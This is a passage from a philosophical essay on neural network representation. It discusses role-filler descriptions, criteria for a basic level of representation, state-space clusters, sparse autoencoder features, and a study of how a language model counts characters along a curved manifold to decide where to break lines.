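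Distributed fillers can help a network handle a name in a new role, but not always. Suppose John is (1, 1), Mary is (1, −1), and Ann is halfway between them at (1, 0). A linear layer's output for the average of two inputs is the average of its outputs for each. So if the layer has learned to return the correct vector when either John or Mary is the agent, it must also return the correct vector for Ann, even if Ann was never an agent in training. But if the vectors had a third component that only Ann used, training would leave the weights on that component unchanged and the layer would fail. The state has the same role-and-filler structure in both cases, so the layer's success depends on whether the new name shares its features with familiar ones.

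A well-structured state is therefore not enough to make a network systematic. This fits Phillips's claim that the critical issue is not whether the constituents are concatenative or functional. According to the encyclopedia, Phillips later argued, against Marcus, that classical architectures do no better with new words. This is plausible, since a symbol system can't apply its rules for nouns to a new word until it is given the word's category.

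These networks were tiny, so we cannot infer from their failures what much larger networks with a different design can learn. The failures do show that a good score on new sentences means little until we know how those sentences differ from the training sentences.

### Replacing a state with its description

One way to test whether a network's state has constituents is to describe the state as fillers assigned to roles, replace the state with one built from that description, and check whether the network still works. This test is more direct than measuring performance on new sentences, which gives only indirect evidence about constituents.

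The researcher records a layer's state h for many inputs and chooses a set of roles. Gradient descent then finds vectors for the fillers and roles, together with a matrix W and a constant b, that make

ĥ = W(f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + …) + b

as close as possible to h, with the tensor products written out as one long vector. For new inputs, the researcher calculates ĥ from the fillers and roles alone, gives it to the rest of the network in place of h, and counts how many outputs are still correct. Unlike an interchange intervention, this test replaces the whole state with a reconstruction, so the network loses everything that the description leaves out.

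Testing ĥ requires running the network with ĥ in place of h, because ĥ can match h closely and still omit information the network needs. Suppose a layer encodes the topic of a sentence as 10 or −10 along one direction, and who did what to whom as 1 or −1 along another. If the two are independent and each value is equally common, a description that captures only the topic explains 99% of the variance, but a network using it to name the agent would do no better than chance.

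In Network A, the result depends on which layer is tested. The inputs have two roles, subject and predicate, each with its own units. Before the activation function is applied, the weighted sum at each hidden unit is exactly the subject's contribution plus the predicate's. A role-and-filler description therefore fits these sums perfectly, and replacing the sums with that description changes none of the network's answers. But the same would be true with random weights, so these results reflect only how Ramsey and colleagues arranged the inputs.

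The same description must fail after the activation function. If each hidden vector were a subject vector plus a predicate vector, the weighted sum at the output would be a score for the subject plus a score for the predicate. As shown earlier, no such scores can give the right answers to all four propositions about dogs, fish, fleas and fins, or to all four about dogs, fish, legs and scales. These two groups share no propositions, so a network that fit the description would get at least two of the sixteen training propositions wrong.

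A description of the hidden layer that adds a score for the subject to a score for the predicate might get only two of the 16 propositions wrong. If fish score 2, dogs and cats 0, mammal predicates 1 and fish predicates 0, and any total above 0.5 counts as true, the only errors are "Fish have fleas" and "Fish have legs". These errors show that the layer also encodes how subject and predicate combine, which the description omits. Its 87.5% accuracy is therefore not strong evidence that the layer consists of a subject part and a predicate part.

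A description with no subject or predicate does better. We can replace the hidden vector for every true proposition with the average of the ten true ones, and the vector for every false proposition with the average of the six false ones. The output unit takes a weighted sum, so its sum for an average vector is the average of the original sums. Each true proposition originally gave an output above 0.9, so the average true vector does too. The average false vector likewise gives an output below 0.1, so all sixteen answers stay the same.

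This doesn't prove that Network A's hidden layer has no constituents. The network gives only one yes-or-no answer, so the test cannot detect information in the hidden layer that doesn't affect that answer. To test for constituents, we need a network that still has to use the state for several tasks, such as naming the agent, naming the patient and repeating the whole sentence. A description that stored only one of these answers would then fail at the other tasks.

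The choice of sentences matters as much as the task, because only sentences that could be reversed show whether roles are part of the network's state. Suppose 90 of 100 test sentences make sense in only one direction, such as "The gardener watered the roses", and 10 could be reversed, such as "John loves Mary". If the state listed the words without their roles, the network could still work out who did what in the 90 and guess correctly in about half of the other 10. It would score about 95% without representing any roles.

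A rival description can also be flexible enough to fit anything. For Network A, we could reproduce every hidden state exactly by giving each combination of subject and predicate its own vector, but we couldn't use this table to predict the hidden state for a combination we had left out. A description with separate parts needs only ten vectors for all 21 combinations, one for each of the three subjects and seven predicates. If it also fits combinations left out of the fitting, that is evidence of recurring parts. Repeating the test on an untrained network would show how much of that success comes from the inputs.

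### Constituents in a language model

A language model is closer to a symbol system than the networks of the 1980s were in that it has a separate vector for each token of the text. When it reads "John loves Mary", it has one vector at the position of "John" and another at the position of "Mary". At the input, this is concatenation. But the vectors soon mix, because attention passes information between positions, and the vector at the last token may have to carry everything the model needs to predict the next word. If that one vector records who loves whom, the problem that Smolensky's method solves arises again.

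A substitution test on that vector would have to compare several sets of roles. In "John loves Mary", the agent is also the first name, so the roles "first name" and "second name" fit as well as "agent" and "patient". The passive "Mary is loved by John" distinguishes the two sets because the agent is now the second name. If the model represents agents, an agent-patient description fitted to active sentences should also work for passive ones. If it represents only the order of the names, that description will wrongly assign Mary the agent role.

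The strongest support for constituents would be a description that still works for names and combinations it was not fitted to, along with evidence that swapping names between roles has the predicted effects. If the description works only for combinations used in the fitting, it may just approximate a state that has no recurring parts. An imperfect score is harder to interpret. Smolensky expects one because he thinks symbolic descriptions are only approximately true of what a network does, but a model that had no constituents and relied on which events are likely could also score fairly well.

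A model's errors could help tell these cases apart. If a model superposes role-and-filler bindings and runs short of independent role vectors, its errors should increase with the number of roles a sentence fills, and it should tend to confuse the fillers of similar roles. A model that relies on how likely events are should make most of its errors on sentences that describe unusual events, even short ones that fill only two roles, such as "The roses watered the gardener".

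## Criteria for the basic level

In the tensor product code for "John loves Mary", the network is in the state (2, 0, 0, 2). We can describe this state as a combination of names and roles or as four activations. We can also describe it by the sum of the last two activations, which is enough to show that John is the agent. Which description gives the basic level depends on what "basic" means.

A level may be basic for content, for processing or for explanation. It is basic for content if the contents of its items combine into the system's other contents, as names and roles combine into the thought that John loves Mary. It is basic for processing if the network's operations act on its items. Here, those items are the four activations, because later units multiply each one by a weight. It is basic for explanation if the best explanation of the network's behaviour has to mention its items. To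 explain why the network outputs John as the agent, we only need the sum of the last two activations.

### Interpretable units and exact laws

The simplest procedure is to start with single units and stop at the lowest level whose items we can interpret. Researchers note which inputs activate a hidden unit, treat whatever those inputs share as the unit's content, and read a pattern of activation as a mixture of such contents. Shea (2003) says in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that Berkeley defended this practice as a matter of principle in 2000.

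Shea thinks that treating individual units or activation patterns as the bearers of content has hampered attempts to find content in networks. The inputs that activate a unit can often be described only by a long list of alternatives. Adding a unit to the layer changes the content of every pattern. Two networks trained on the same task rarely end up with the same contents, and it is unclear how such contents could explain a network's success with new inputs.

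Interpretability also depends on our vocabulary, so the next layer may rely on a unit that we cannot describe. A unit that is easy to describe may also have no effect on the output. Heap and colleagues found easily described features even in networks with random weights, so a good description is weak evidence that an item is one of the network's own units.

Smolensky judged each level by how exact its laws are. He expected exact laws only for units, so by this criterion units are basic for processing. But more than one description of a layer can be exact. If we replace two activations with their sum and their difference, we lose no information and can rewrite all the network's laws in the new terms. Exactness also gives us no reason to stop at units. The physical laws governing the chip that runs the network still hold when the program crashes, yet nobody looks for the network's representations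 in individual transistors.

### Kinds of content and kinds of storage

In *Representational Genera*, John Haugeland classified representations by the kind of content they have. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) summarise his three kinds in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*. Logical representations have contents that stand by themselves. Iconic representations have contents that depend on their relations to other contents, as a place on a map does. Distributed representations have contents linked by similarity or by patterns of stimulus and response.

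We can use this classification to identify what sort of representation we have once we know its content, but not to find where it is in the network. The road network stores each town's position in its own unit. If we rotated the axes of that layer and adjusted the later weights to match, each position would be spread over several units but would still be the same town's position. So we can't use the kind of content to decide whether units or directions are basic. The criterion is even harder to apply to Network A, because we have three candidate contents for the same hidden state and no agreed way to choose between them.

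Van Gelder's criterion for a distributed representation is superposition, meaning that the same units store many items. This makes it hard to assign a content to any single unit, so the vehicles of representation must be patterns across the whole layer.

Sometimes superposition depends only on our choice of axes. In the tensor products for John and Mary, a rotation with some rescaling turns the code in which each name has its own row of units into the one in which both names share all four units. But if a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. For example, if a layer of two units encodes three features along directions 120 degrees apart, at least two of the features will involve both axes for any pair of perpendicular axes we choose. In such a case, superposition is good evidence that units are not basic for content, but it does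 not show which directions carry the features, or whether the vehicles are directions at all.

### The operations a network performs

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani start from what a system can do with its vehicles, so they count only the physical differences that the system responds to. A digital computer's vehicles, for example, are voltage ranges, because its circuits ignore differences within each range. The values each vehicle can take, and the way one vehicle's value limits the values of others, then determine the format of a representation.

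By this standard, the two exclusive-or networks use different formats for the same task. All their hidden units are either on or off. In the first network, the second unit can be on only if the first is, so the state (0, 1) never occurs. In the second network, the units are never on together, so the state (1, 1) never occurs.

Constraints like these can explain what an animal finds easy. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss a case from Camp (2009), who considered how female baboons keep track of rank within and between families. If a baboon stored each relation as a separate sentence, it would have to update many sentences after a single change in rank. In a format like a family tree, moving one individual changes its relations to all the others at once. Camp also thinks a tree explains why baboons show no sign of the wider abilities that a language-like format would give them.

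Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani go further and warn against modelling internal formats on maps or sentences at all. Among place cells in the hippocampus, for example, the important relation is that activity in one cell changes the probability of activity in others. The cells are not arranged like the places they respond to, and there is evidence that the same system handles "distances" between abstract concepts. In a later piece, *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, they argue that comparisons with public representations can lead researchers to overlook simpler hypotheses.

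Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's criterion is the best guide so far to what is basic for processing, but it doesn't identify one level for a whole network. An activation function acts on each unit separately. A weighted sum responds to a direction in state space, since it ignores any change at right angles to its weights. A unit with a threshold responds to a region, since it treats all the points on one side of a boundary alike. An ordinary layer involves at least two of these operations. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani would probably accept this result, as they call their account strongly pluralistic. Their account doesn't cover beliefs, because they leave aside the states of folk psychology.

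### Breaking a tie between two descriptions

Suppose a network receives two non-negative numbers, and its two hidden units compute the numbers' sum and difference. The inputs (3, 1) give hidden values of (4, 2). Two output units then compute half the sum and half the difference of the hidden values, which gives back (3, 1).

We could say the hidden layer represents the sum and the difference, and the output units derive the original numbers from them. Or we could say the layer represents the original numbers along two diagonal directions, and the sum and difference are derived from those. Each description uses two numbers, and we can calculate either pair exactly from the other.

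No linear readout can distinguish between the two descriptions. For example, a readout that weights the sum by 1 and the difference by 2 gives 4 + 2 × 2 = 8. The same readout weights the original numbers, 3 and 1, by 3 and −1, which gives 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. In general, weights of u and v on the sum and difference are equivalent to weights of u + v and u − v on the original numbers. Shea cites a similar result from Smolensky (1986) that if a network's activation functions are all linear, one can replace its distributed representations with local ones without changing its behaviour.

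Applying a nonlinear function to each unit can break the tie. Suppose each hidden unit now outputs max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. The inputs (3, 1) still give the outputs (3, 1). But the inputs (1, 3) give hidden values of (4, −2), which become (4, 0), and the outputs are (2, 2).

The network keeps the sum of the two numbers and replaces a negative difference with zero, and neither step depends on the other quantity. In terms of the original numbers, the network replaces both with their average whenever the second is larger, so each output then depends on both inputs. For instance, if the second input is 3, raising the first from 1 to 2 changes both outputs from 2 to 2.5. Sum and difference are therefore basic for processing in this network.

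This way of breaking the tie would fail if the first input were never smaller than the second, because the function would then never change anything. Even when it works, the level that is basic for processing may not be the one we need for explanation. The third network for hierarchical equality spreads its values for the two equalities, s1 and s2, over two units and compares how far each unit is from zero. Since it measures each unit's distance separately, the units are basic for processing. But to predict what happens when we exchange only the first pair's equality with another input's, we need s1 and s2, which lie along the diagonals.

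### Short descriptions that predict

Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* argues that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item. The description may be useful even if it contains some errors. Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule. A small shape called a glider moves diagonally across the grid. Someone who follows gliders can predict much of what will happen without calculating every cell, although the rule mentions only cells. Dennett used the idea to argue that beliefs are real patterns in what people do.

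By this criterion, the road network's map is a real pattern. Its four positions replace a list of twelve answers to questions about which of two towns is nearer to a third. The map can also be used to predict answers that are not on the list. Adding a fifth town raises the number of such questions to 30, and one more number, the new town's position, is enough to answer the 18 new ones.

The shortest description of a network's answers doesn't always match what the network stores. The answers here depend only on the distances between neighbouring towns, which are 2, 3 and 4 kilometres, so three numbers are enough to describe them, but the network stores four positions. Moving R from kilometre 5 to kilometre 3 changes one stored position but two distances, from 3 to 1 and from 4 to 6, so positions are better for predicting the effects of a single fault. Compression is therefore a more reliable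 criterion when the data include the results of interventions as well as ordinary answers.

Dennett accepted that two different patterns could both be real in the same data, each with its own balance of simplicity and error. This is reasonable if we want to know which descriptions are useful, but it doesn't settle which items are the network's own.

Geiger and colleagues give a reason to take short descriptions more seriously. They cite evidence that both people and neural networks learn in ways that fit principles of compression, so a network that has found a general solution to a task may have found one that we would also describe briefly. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables inside a model. Locating these variables helped predict whether the model would still succeed when the task changed in an irrelevant way, such as when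 a price appeared in Turkish lira. But Geiger and colleagues expect such predictions to work only if the supposed vehicles are native to the way the system operates, and a short algorithm found through a contrived alignment map would not meet this condition.

### Kinds shared by different networks

Ramsey and colleagues complained that networks storing the same proposition share no projectable feature. Shea turns this complaint into requirements for an account of a network's vehicles. The account should describe how the network works while ignoring the details of its weights. It should also apply to other networks trained on the same task and help explain why they succeed with new inputs.

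Shea argues that clusters in state space meet these requirements. To find them, a researcher runs the training samples through the trained network, plots the hidden activation vector of each correctly classified sample, and groups nearby points into clusters. Each cluster is a vehicle that represents the property its samples share and that distinguishes them from samples in other clusters, as long as this property is relevant to the network's task. If a new sample falls into the cluster but lacks the property, the network misrepresents it.

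Shea's main argument is that nearby points produce similar signals in the next layer, whatever the weights. This holds if the points are close enough and the units respond gradually, but distance in general is a poor guide to how a network treats its states. In the second exclusive-or network, the hidden states (0, 1) and (1, 0) are 1.41 apart and lead to the same output, while (0, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1 apart and lead to different outputs. Shea accepts that later weights can bring distant points together. We therefore have to look at those weights as well as the distances to find out which groups matter.

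In the more radical version of Shea's proposal, all the points in a cluster count as the same item, just as a computer treats all voltages within a range as the same digit. But if a later layer responds to differences within a cluster, Shea adds a lower level of items to capture them, so his account doesn't always give a network a single level either. He also thinks the content of a cluster is a complete claim, something like "this sample is a vowel", rather than the equivalent of a word, and he does not expect clusters to combine as the parts of a sentence do.

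His best evidence that different networks share such items came from Aarre Laakso and Gary Cottrell. In an earlier paper, *How Can I Know What You Think?*, they had proposed comparing networks by the distances between representations within each network. This works even when the networks have different numbers of units. Suppose that red, orange and blue produce the hidden vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 3) in one network, and (0, 0, 0), (0, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.6, 0.5) in another. We can't compare the vectors directly, but in both networks red and orange are the closest pair, orange and blue come next, and red and blue are furthest apart.

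In a comparison published in 2000, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the samples in four ways, using 96, 12, 5 or 1 input units, and varied the hidden layer from 1 to 10 units. For each network, they ranked all pairs of samples by the distance between their hidden vectors. They measured the agreement between networks with a statistic that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Shea reports that every comparison between trained networks gave a high score, except where a hidden layer had fewer than three units. Comparisons between the input layers did not show this agreement.

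That last result makes it unlikely that the networks agreed only because of their input codes. But all the networks had the same five colours as targets, and a network that learns to separate five colours will tend to put samples of the same colour close together. Shea says the hidden clusters in these networks seem to roughly approximate the output categories. The study therefore shows that networks with different weights and sizes can share an arrangement of states, but it is weaker evidence that they share anything beyond what their training required.

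Paul Churchland also used the results to argue that the content of a point in state space depends partly on its position relative to other points. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied that networks with different numbers of hidden units could not share contents, because each extra unit would add a dimension of meaning. Shea answers that they wrongly assume that single units carry meaning. If clusters carry it instead, a layer of four units and a layer of ten can have the same contents, because they can sort samples into the same groups.

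#### What Networks A and B could share

The same method would work on Networks A and B. They have 16 training propositions in common, so we can rank the resulting 120 pairs by hidden distance in each network. If the rankings agreed, the networks would share a feature that we can describe in connectionist terms without mentioning particular weights. If we could also use the same clusters to predict where an untrained proposition such as "Cats have legs" would fall, the feature would be projectable.

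The hand-set network with two hidden units shows what this could look like. Its hidden states put the sixteen propositions into three groups: seven true ones about dogs and cats, three true ones about fish, and six false ones. Changing one bias teaches the network that fish have eggs, which moves that proposition from the false group to the group of true ones about fish and leaves all the others where they were. The two versions have different parameters and store different information, but they clearly have the same three kinds of state.

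Such a result for Networks A and B would need a control, because they use the same input codes and two untrained networks might also rank the pairs alike. A match produced by training would answer the objection that the networks share nothing projectable, but it would not show that they have separate beliefs. In the hand-set network, "Dogs have fur" shares its state with six other propositions, so the shared kind is "true proposition about a mammal" rather than "belief that dogs have fur".

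#### When distances mislead

Two networks can do the same task with different arrangements of states. In the first exclusive-or network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden vector, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the two vectors that are furthest apart. In the second network, the reverse is true. Both networks have a direction that separates matching bits from differing ones and controls the output, but a comparison of distances would miss it. Shea allows for such cases by treating agreement on Laakso and Cottrell's measure as strong evidence of shared content, but not as a requirement for it.

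Matching distances can also be misleading. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that contradictory findings about brains and artificial networks may arise because researchers draw wrong conclusions about mechanism when they compare patterns of distances. Shea retells a story that shows how this could happen. A network learned to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them, but it failed on new ones because all the original tank pictures had been taken in the morning and the rest in the afternoon. On the original photographs, a network that detected tanks and one that detected morning light could produce the same clusters. The researchers never published the case, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

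Researchers also don't agree on how to measure the similarity. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes the field as full of competing methods. The usual distance measures share a limitation that matters more for our question than the choice of method. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that a table of distances abstracts from the roles of individual neurons. If we rotate the axes of a layer, every unit's activations change but all the distances stay the same, so we can't use such a table to determine whether units or directions are basic.

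### Dynamical and computational descriptions

Clusters are groups of separate states, but many systems move through a series of states as they work. In *Contents, vehicles, and complex data analysis in neuroscience*, Burnston (2020) argues that in parts of the brain the vehicle is the path of a whole population of neurons through its state space. He argues against the view, which he finds in Shea's later work, that each step of an algorithm has its own separate part of the brain. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex often respond to several aspects of a task at once, so researchers cannot sort them into groups with one content each. They instead use methods such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the population's activity varies most, and then see how the path changes with the task.

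Burnston is still a realist about representation, because he thinks we can tell vehicles apart by the different ways aspects of the task influence the path. His evidence counts strongly against single neurons as the basic vehicles. It counts less against directions, because each variable can have its own direction even when units respond to several variables, as in the third network for hierarchical equality.

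Some philosophers would go further and replace talk of computation with dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. A central idea is the attractor, a state or set of states towards which the system tends to move. The network for the Necker cube has an attractor for each way of seeing the cube. A bifurcation occurs when a gradual change in conditions alters the attractors themselves, for instance by splitting one into two.

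The philosopher Teed Rockwell argued that sets of attractors that change in this way could produce the same behaviour as a program in LISP, a programming language long used in AI. Clark replied, in *Commentary on "The Modularity of Dynamic Systems"*, that showing this was not enough to reduce the program to the dynamics. A complete physical description can also specify a machine that computes any LISP function, but it doesn't follow that we need that description to understand what the machine can do with information. Rockwell would also have to show that the dynamical description brings a gain in explanation or, "at the very least, no explanatory loss".

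In *Reply to Clark and Van Gelder*, Rockwell accepts much of this. He says he is looking for something like identities between computational and dynamical entities, and so is less of an eliminativist than van Gelder, who also defends dynamical explanation. He expects to keep much of the computational vocabulary, although the meanings of its terms may change as much as that of "atom" has since John Dalton's time. He accepts Clark's label "dynamic computationalism" with some reservations, and regards the whole matter as an empirical question.

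If there are such identities, the dynamical description does not replace the computational one, just as molecular biology did not do away with genes. Clark's demand is still useful, because we can apply it to any two levels. Unlike the list of interpretations, the dynamical description of the Necker cube network explains which starting states lead to which interpretation. But it doesn't show that one attractor is a way of seeing a cube and that another, with two front faces, is an impossible object. If we kept only the dynamics, we couldn't explain why some final states count as mistakes.

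What counts as a loss depends on what we want to explain. Chirimuuta argues in *Evaluating Neural Representations* that neuroscientists talk of representation partly to simplify. A neuron's activity has countless causes inside the brain, and saying that it represents an edge directs attention to the object outside the brain that matters for action. She compares this with the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between two explanations of why a warbler migrates. One is the hormones that make it leave on a certain day, the other is the food at its destination, and neither could replace the other. Similarly, the 73 weights and biases of Network A explain why one of its outputs is slightly above 0.9, while the match between subject and predicate may explain why it is right about cats' legs.

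### One basic level or several

The table shows how the criteria apply to the levels. It leaves out weights, because the criteria concern states that change from one input to the next. "Open" means that the criterion doesn't settle the matter.

| Criterion | Units | Directions | Regions | Algorithms | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest interpretable level | yes, if we can interpret them | only if units fail | only if lower levels fail | only if lower levels fail | only if lower levels fail |
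| Exact laws | yes | yes, after a reversible recoding | usually not | only if the abstraction is exact | no |
| Kind of content | open | open | open | open | open |
| Superposition | no, if no rotation removes it | possible | possible | open | open |
| Operations performed | yes, for activation functions | yes, for weighted sums | yes, for thresholds | open | not covered |
| Compression and prediction | rarely | sometimes | sometimes | often | often |
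| Kinds shared across networks | rarely | sometimes | yes, where clusters match | sometimes | open |

The case for a single basic level is that a network is a definite mechanism, and some descriptions fit it better than others. The sum and difference described the hidden values as well as the original numbers did only until we knew what the network did with those values. A single level can also be basic in every sense, as the stored positions are in the road network. They determine the content of every answer, the network subtracts them, and we need them to explain why one fault produces exactly two errors. Without a basic level, it would be harder to say what the fault is, since it can be described as one wrong position or as two wrong distances.

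One objection is that the criteria need not select the same level. They select different levels even in networks with two or four hidden units, because content, processing and explanation have different requirements. A larger network may also store one variable in a unit, another along a direction and a third in a set of clusters, and may change the format between layers. Researchers would then have to ask which level is basic for a particular variable at a particular step.

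The two cases are compatible if the claim about a definite mechanism applies to one step at a time. Given a layer, the inputs it receives and the operation that comes next, there is often a fact about which description separates the quantities that the network handles separately. For the whole network to have a single basic level, that description would have to use the same kind of item at every step, and the network's other contents would have to be built from items of that kind. The road network meets this requirement because someone designed it to. Training only rewards correct outputs, so we would have to study a trained network to find out whether it meets the requirement.

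## Comparing the candidate levels in current language models

Nobody designed the internal states of a large language model, so researchers have to propose units for them. The main candidates are neurons, directions, dictionary features, curves, parts of the weights, and a shared space of concepts that the model can put into words. Two recent studies at Anthropic examined how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text, so we can compare most of the candidates on a single task.

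### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neuron, or single unit, is the easiest candidate to find because it is part of the architecture. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units encoded attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge". Williams and colleagues report that researchers came to doubt this simple matching as models grew. Many now think that models store features in superposition, using more directions than a layer has units. A layer of n units has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular.

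The earlier example of three features in a layer of two units shows why this works only if few features are active at once. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit reads a feature by taking the weighted sum along its direction. If only the first feature is active, the sum is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others, so a threshold at zero removes the interference. If the first two are active, the sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the threshold still picks out the right features. But if all three are active, they cancel, and the state is the same as when none is active.

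Superposition counts against neurons as the basic level for content, but it doesn't show which directions carry the features. Even a layer of two units has infinitely many directions, so researchers need a rule for choosing among them, and a sparse autoencoder supplies one.

### Dictionary features that split

A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder has to choose how many features its dictionary will contain. In a larger dictionary, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to decide which dictionary is right.

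Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether there is one complete list of features that have no parts. They combined features from dictionaries of different sizes and concluded that the dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and found that many directions in the larger dictionary were combinations of features from a smaller one.

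As shown earlier, an autoencoder may learn a single direction for a compound such as "red square" just because its parts often occur together. Whether the model treats red squares as a unit depends on what the next layer does with that direction.

Dictionaries of the same size can also differ. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper with this result, "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". This is harder to explain away than splitting, where the larger dictionary might just describe the same model in more detail. That explanation doesn't work for two dictionaries that differ only in their random starting weights.

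We would expect both effects if some of the model's units were curves. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. A dictionary with eight evenly spaced directions has one within 22.5 degrees of every time, and a dictionary with sixteen has one within 11.25 degrees. More directions always give a closer fit, so no dictionary size is final. Turning all eight directions by 22.5 degrees gives a second dictionary that is just as good and shares no direction with the first. However, dictionaries could also disagree because they failed to find features that do exist, as most of them did in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. We therefore can't identify the real units from instability alone.

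Leask and colleagues themselves say that dictionary features may still be useful, and that researchers could choose a dictionary size to suit the task. Williams and colleagues, who doubt that there is one true decomposition, make a comparison with biology. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and interpretability researchers could likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention.

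Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect each network to have one ideal explanation. But they compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists posit to explain what they can observe, and they don't assume that the network stores features in the way a sparse autoencoder requires. On this view, the failures of dictionaries don't count against features. Until someone says how else to identify features, though, "feature" is only a name for whatever the right units turn out to be.

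### Counting characters along a line

The best-studied case of a curved unit is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model's input doesn't include the length of each token. It has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In their main example, the line is 50 characters wide and already contains 42, so the next word, "aluminum", does not fit.

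Gurnee and colleagues started with a dictionary of 10 million features and found ten that tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts, two features were active at once. Because of this overlap, the researchers suspected that the features approximated a continuous shape. They averaged the model's states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve.

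A linear probe could predict the count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But the model does not simply store the count along that direction. One problem with storing it that way is that attention compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, attention could only multiply them. A count of 45 in a line of 50 would give 2,250, while a count of 60 in a line of 100 would give 6,000, although the first line is much closer to its end.

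Attention can make the comparison if the count and the width are represented as angles on a circle. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees, and attention turns the count forward by 10 degrees before comparing it with the width. The count of 45 now lines up with the width of 50, so two vectors of length 1 give a score of 1. The count of 60 ends up 70 degrees short of the width of 100, so the score is only 0.34. The score is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width.

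Haiku does something similar with its more complicated curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads (parts of a layer that each carry out a separate attention calculation) that rotate the count curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads that rotate the curve by different amounts can together tell such cases apart. The twists in the curve also keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, which would be difficult if all 150 counts lay on one straight line.

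Interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. When the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer, predictions became much worse where the line should have broken, but changed little elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line.

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small model trained only to predict line breaks. Removing the count dimensions early in training had no effect. The curve formed at about the time the model's predictions became accurate, and the curve's influence on them grew. This makes it less likely that the curve is a side effect of some other way of doing the task.

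### The count as ten features and as one curve

The ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same states. We can reconstruct the curve from the features with only slight kinks, but the two descriptions are useful for different things:

| | Ten dictionary features | Curve in six dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| How a state encodes the count | by which features are active, and how strongly | by the nearest point on the curve |
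| Intervention that should change the count | weaken the active features and strengthen others | move the state to another point on the curve |
| What the description explains best | how the count combines with the planned next word | how turning the curve detects the end of a line |
| What it leaves unexplained | why the line-end calculation needs several heads | how the model chooses the next word |

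The curve also led Gurnee and colleagues to a correct prediction. After finding one head that turns it, they expected to find others, because a single head could not produce an output with enough curvature. They say a description in terms of features alone carries a "complexity tax", meaning it can be true but needlessly complicated.

The heads' weights can be written in terms of either description, so we can't choose between the two by asking which fits the line-end calculation. But the thresholds that make a feature active or inactive belong to the dictionary, not to Haiku. The heads apply the same linear operation to the whole six-dimensional space, whether or not a state lies along one of the ten feature directions, so dictionary features are not basic for processing at this step. The curve isn't either, because the heads would apply the same operation to a point off the curve. However,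 the curve describes which states actually occur, and we need that fact to explain why turning them works, so the curve is the better candidate for what is basic for explanation.

The features are still needed. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned from the features what to look for. They also relied on features alone for the parts of the task that involve word meanings, where nobody knew which curve to draw.

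The count features were more stable than the general evidence on splitting would suggest, with very similar ranges in dictionaries of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because the count starts from zero on every line, which gives the pattern a fixed starting point that a circle lacks. Some features still split. Of three features active between about 20 and 45 characters, one responded in lines of any width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line.

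Neither description covers the whole behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width, or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. Both descriptions also fail to predict that inserting the characters "@@" into the text would make the model much less likely to break the line correctly. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect. In listings of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where a new count might start. Some of the heads that count from the last line break also attended to "@@", even in ordinary prose.

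### Parts of the weights

Features and curves both describe the states a model can be in. The weights determine what it does with those states, and the researchers found the "@@" error by examining what particular heads attend to. This is a reason to look for units in the weights as well.

A model's weights are already divided into parts, such as attention heads, but these parts may not correspond to the model's functions. In Haiku's first layer, five heads are important for counting. Each head's output varies along a nearly straight line, and the curve that represents the count appears only when we add the outputs together. One head may also have more than one function, as its response to "@@" suggests.

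An alternative is to rewrite the weights as a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that only a few are needed for each input. For example, the unit discussed earlier, with weights (2, 1), splits into (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), and each part produced the whole output for one of the two inputs the unit had to handle. But on the input (1, 0), the parts contribute 1.5 and 0.5, so both are needed. Whether the split looks natural therefore depends on which inputs the unit usually receives.

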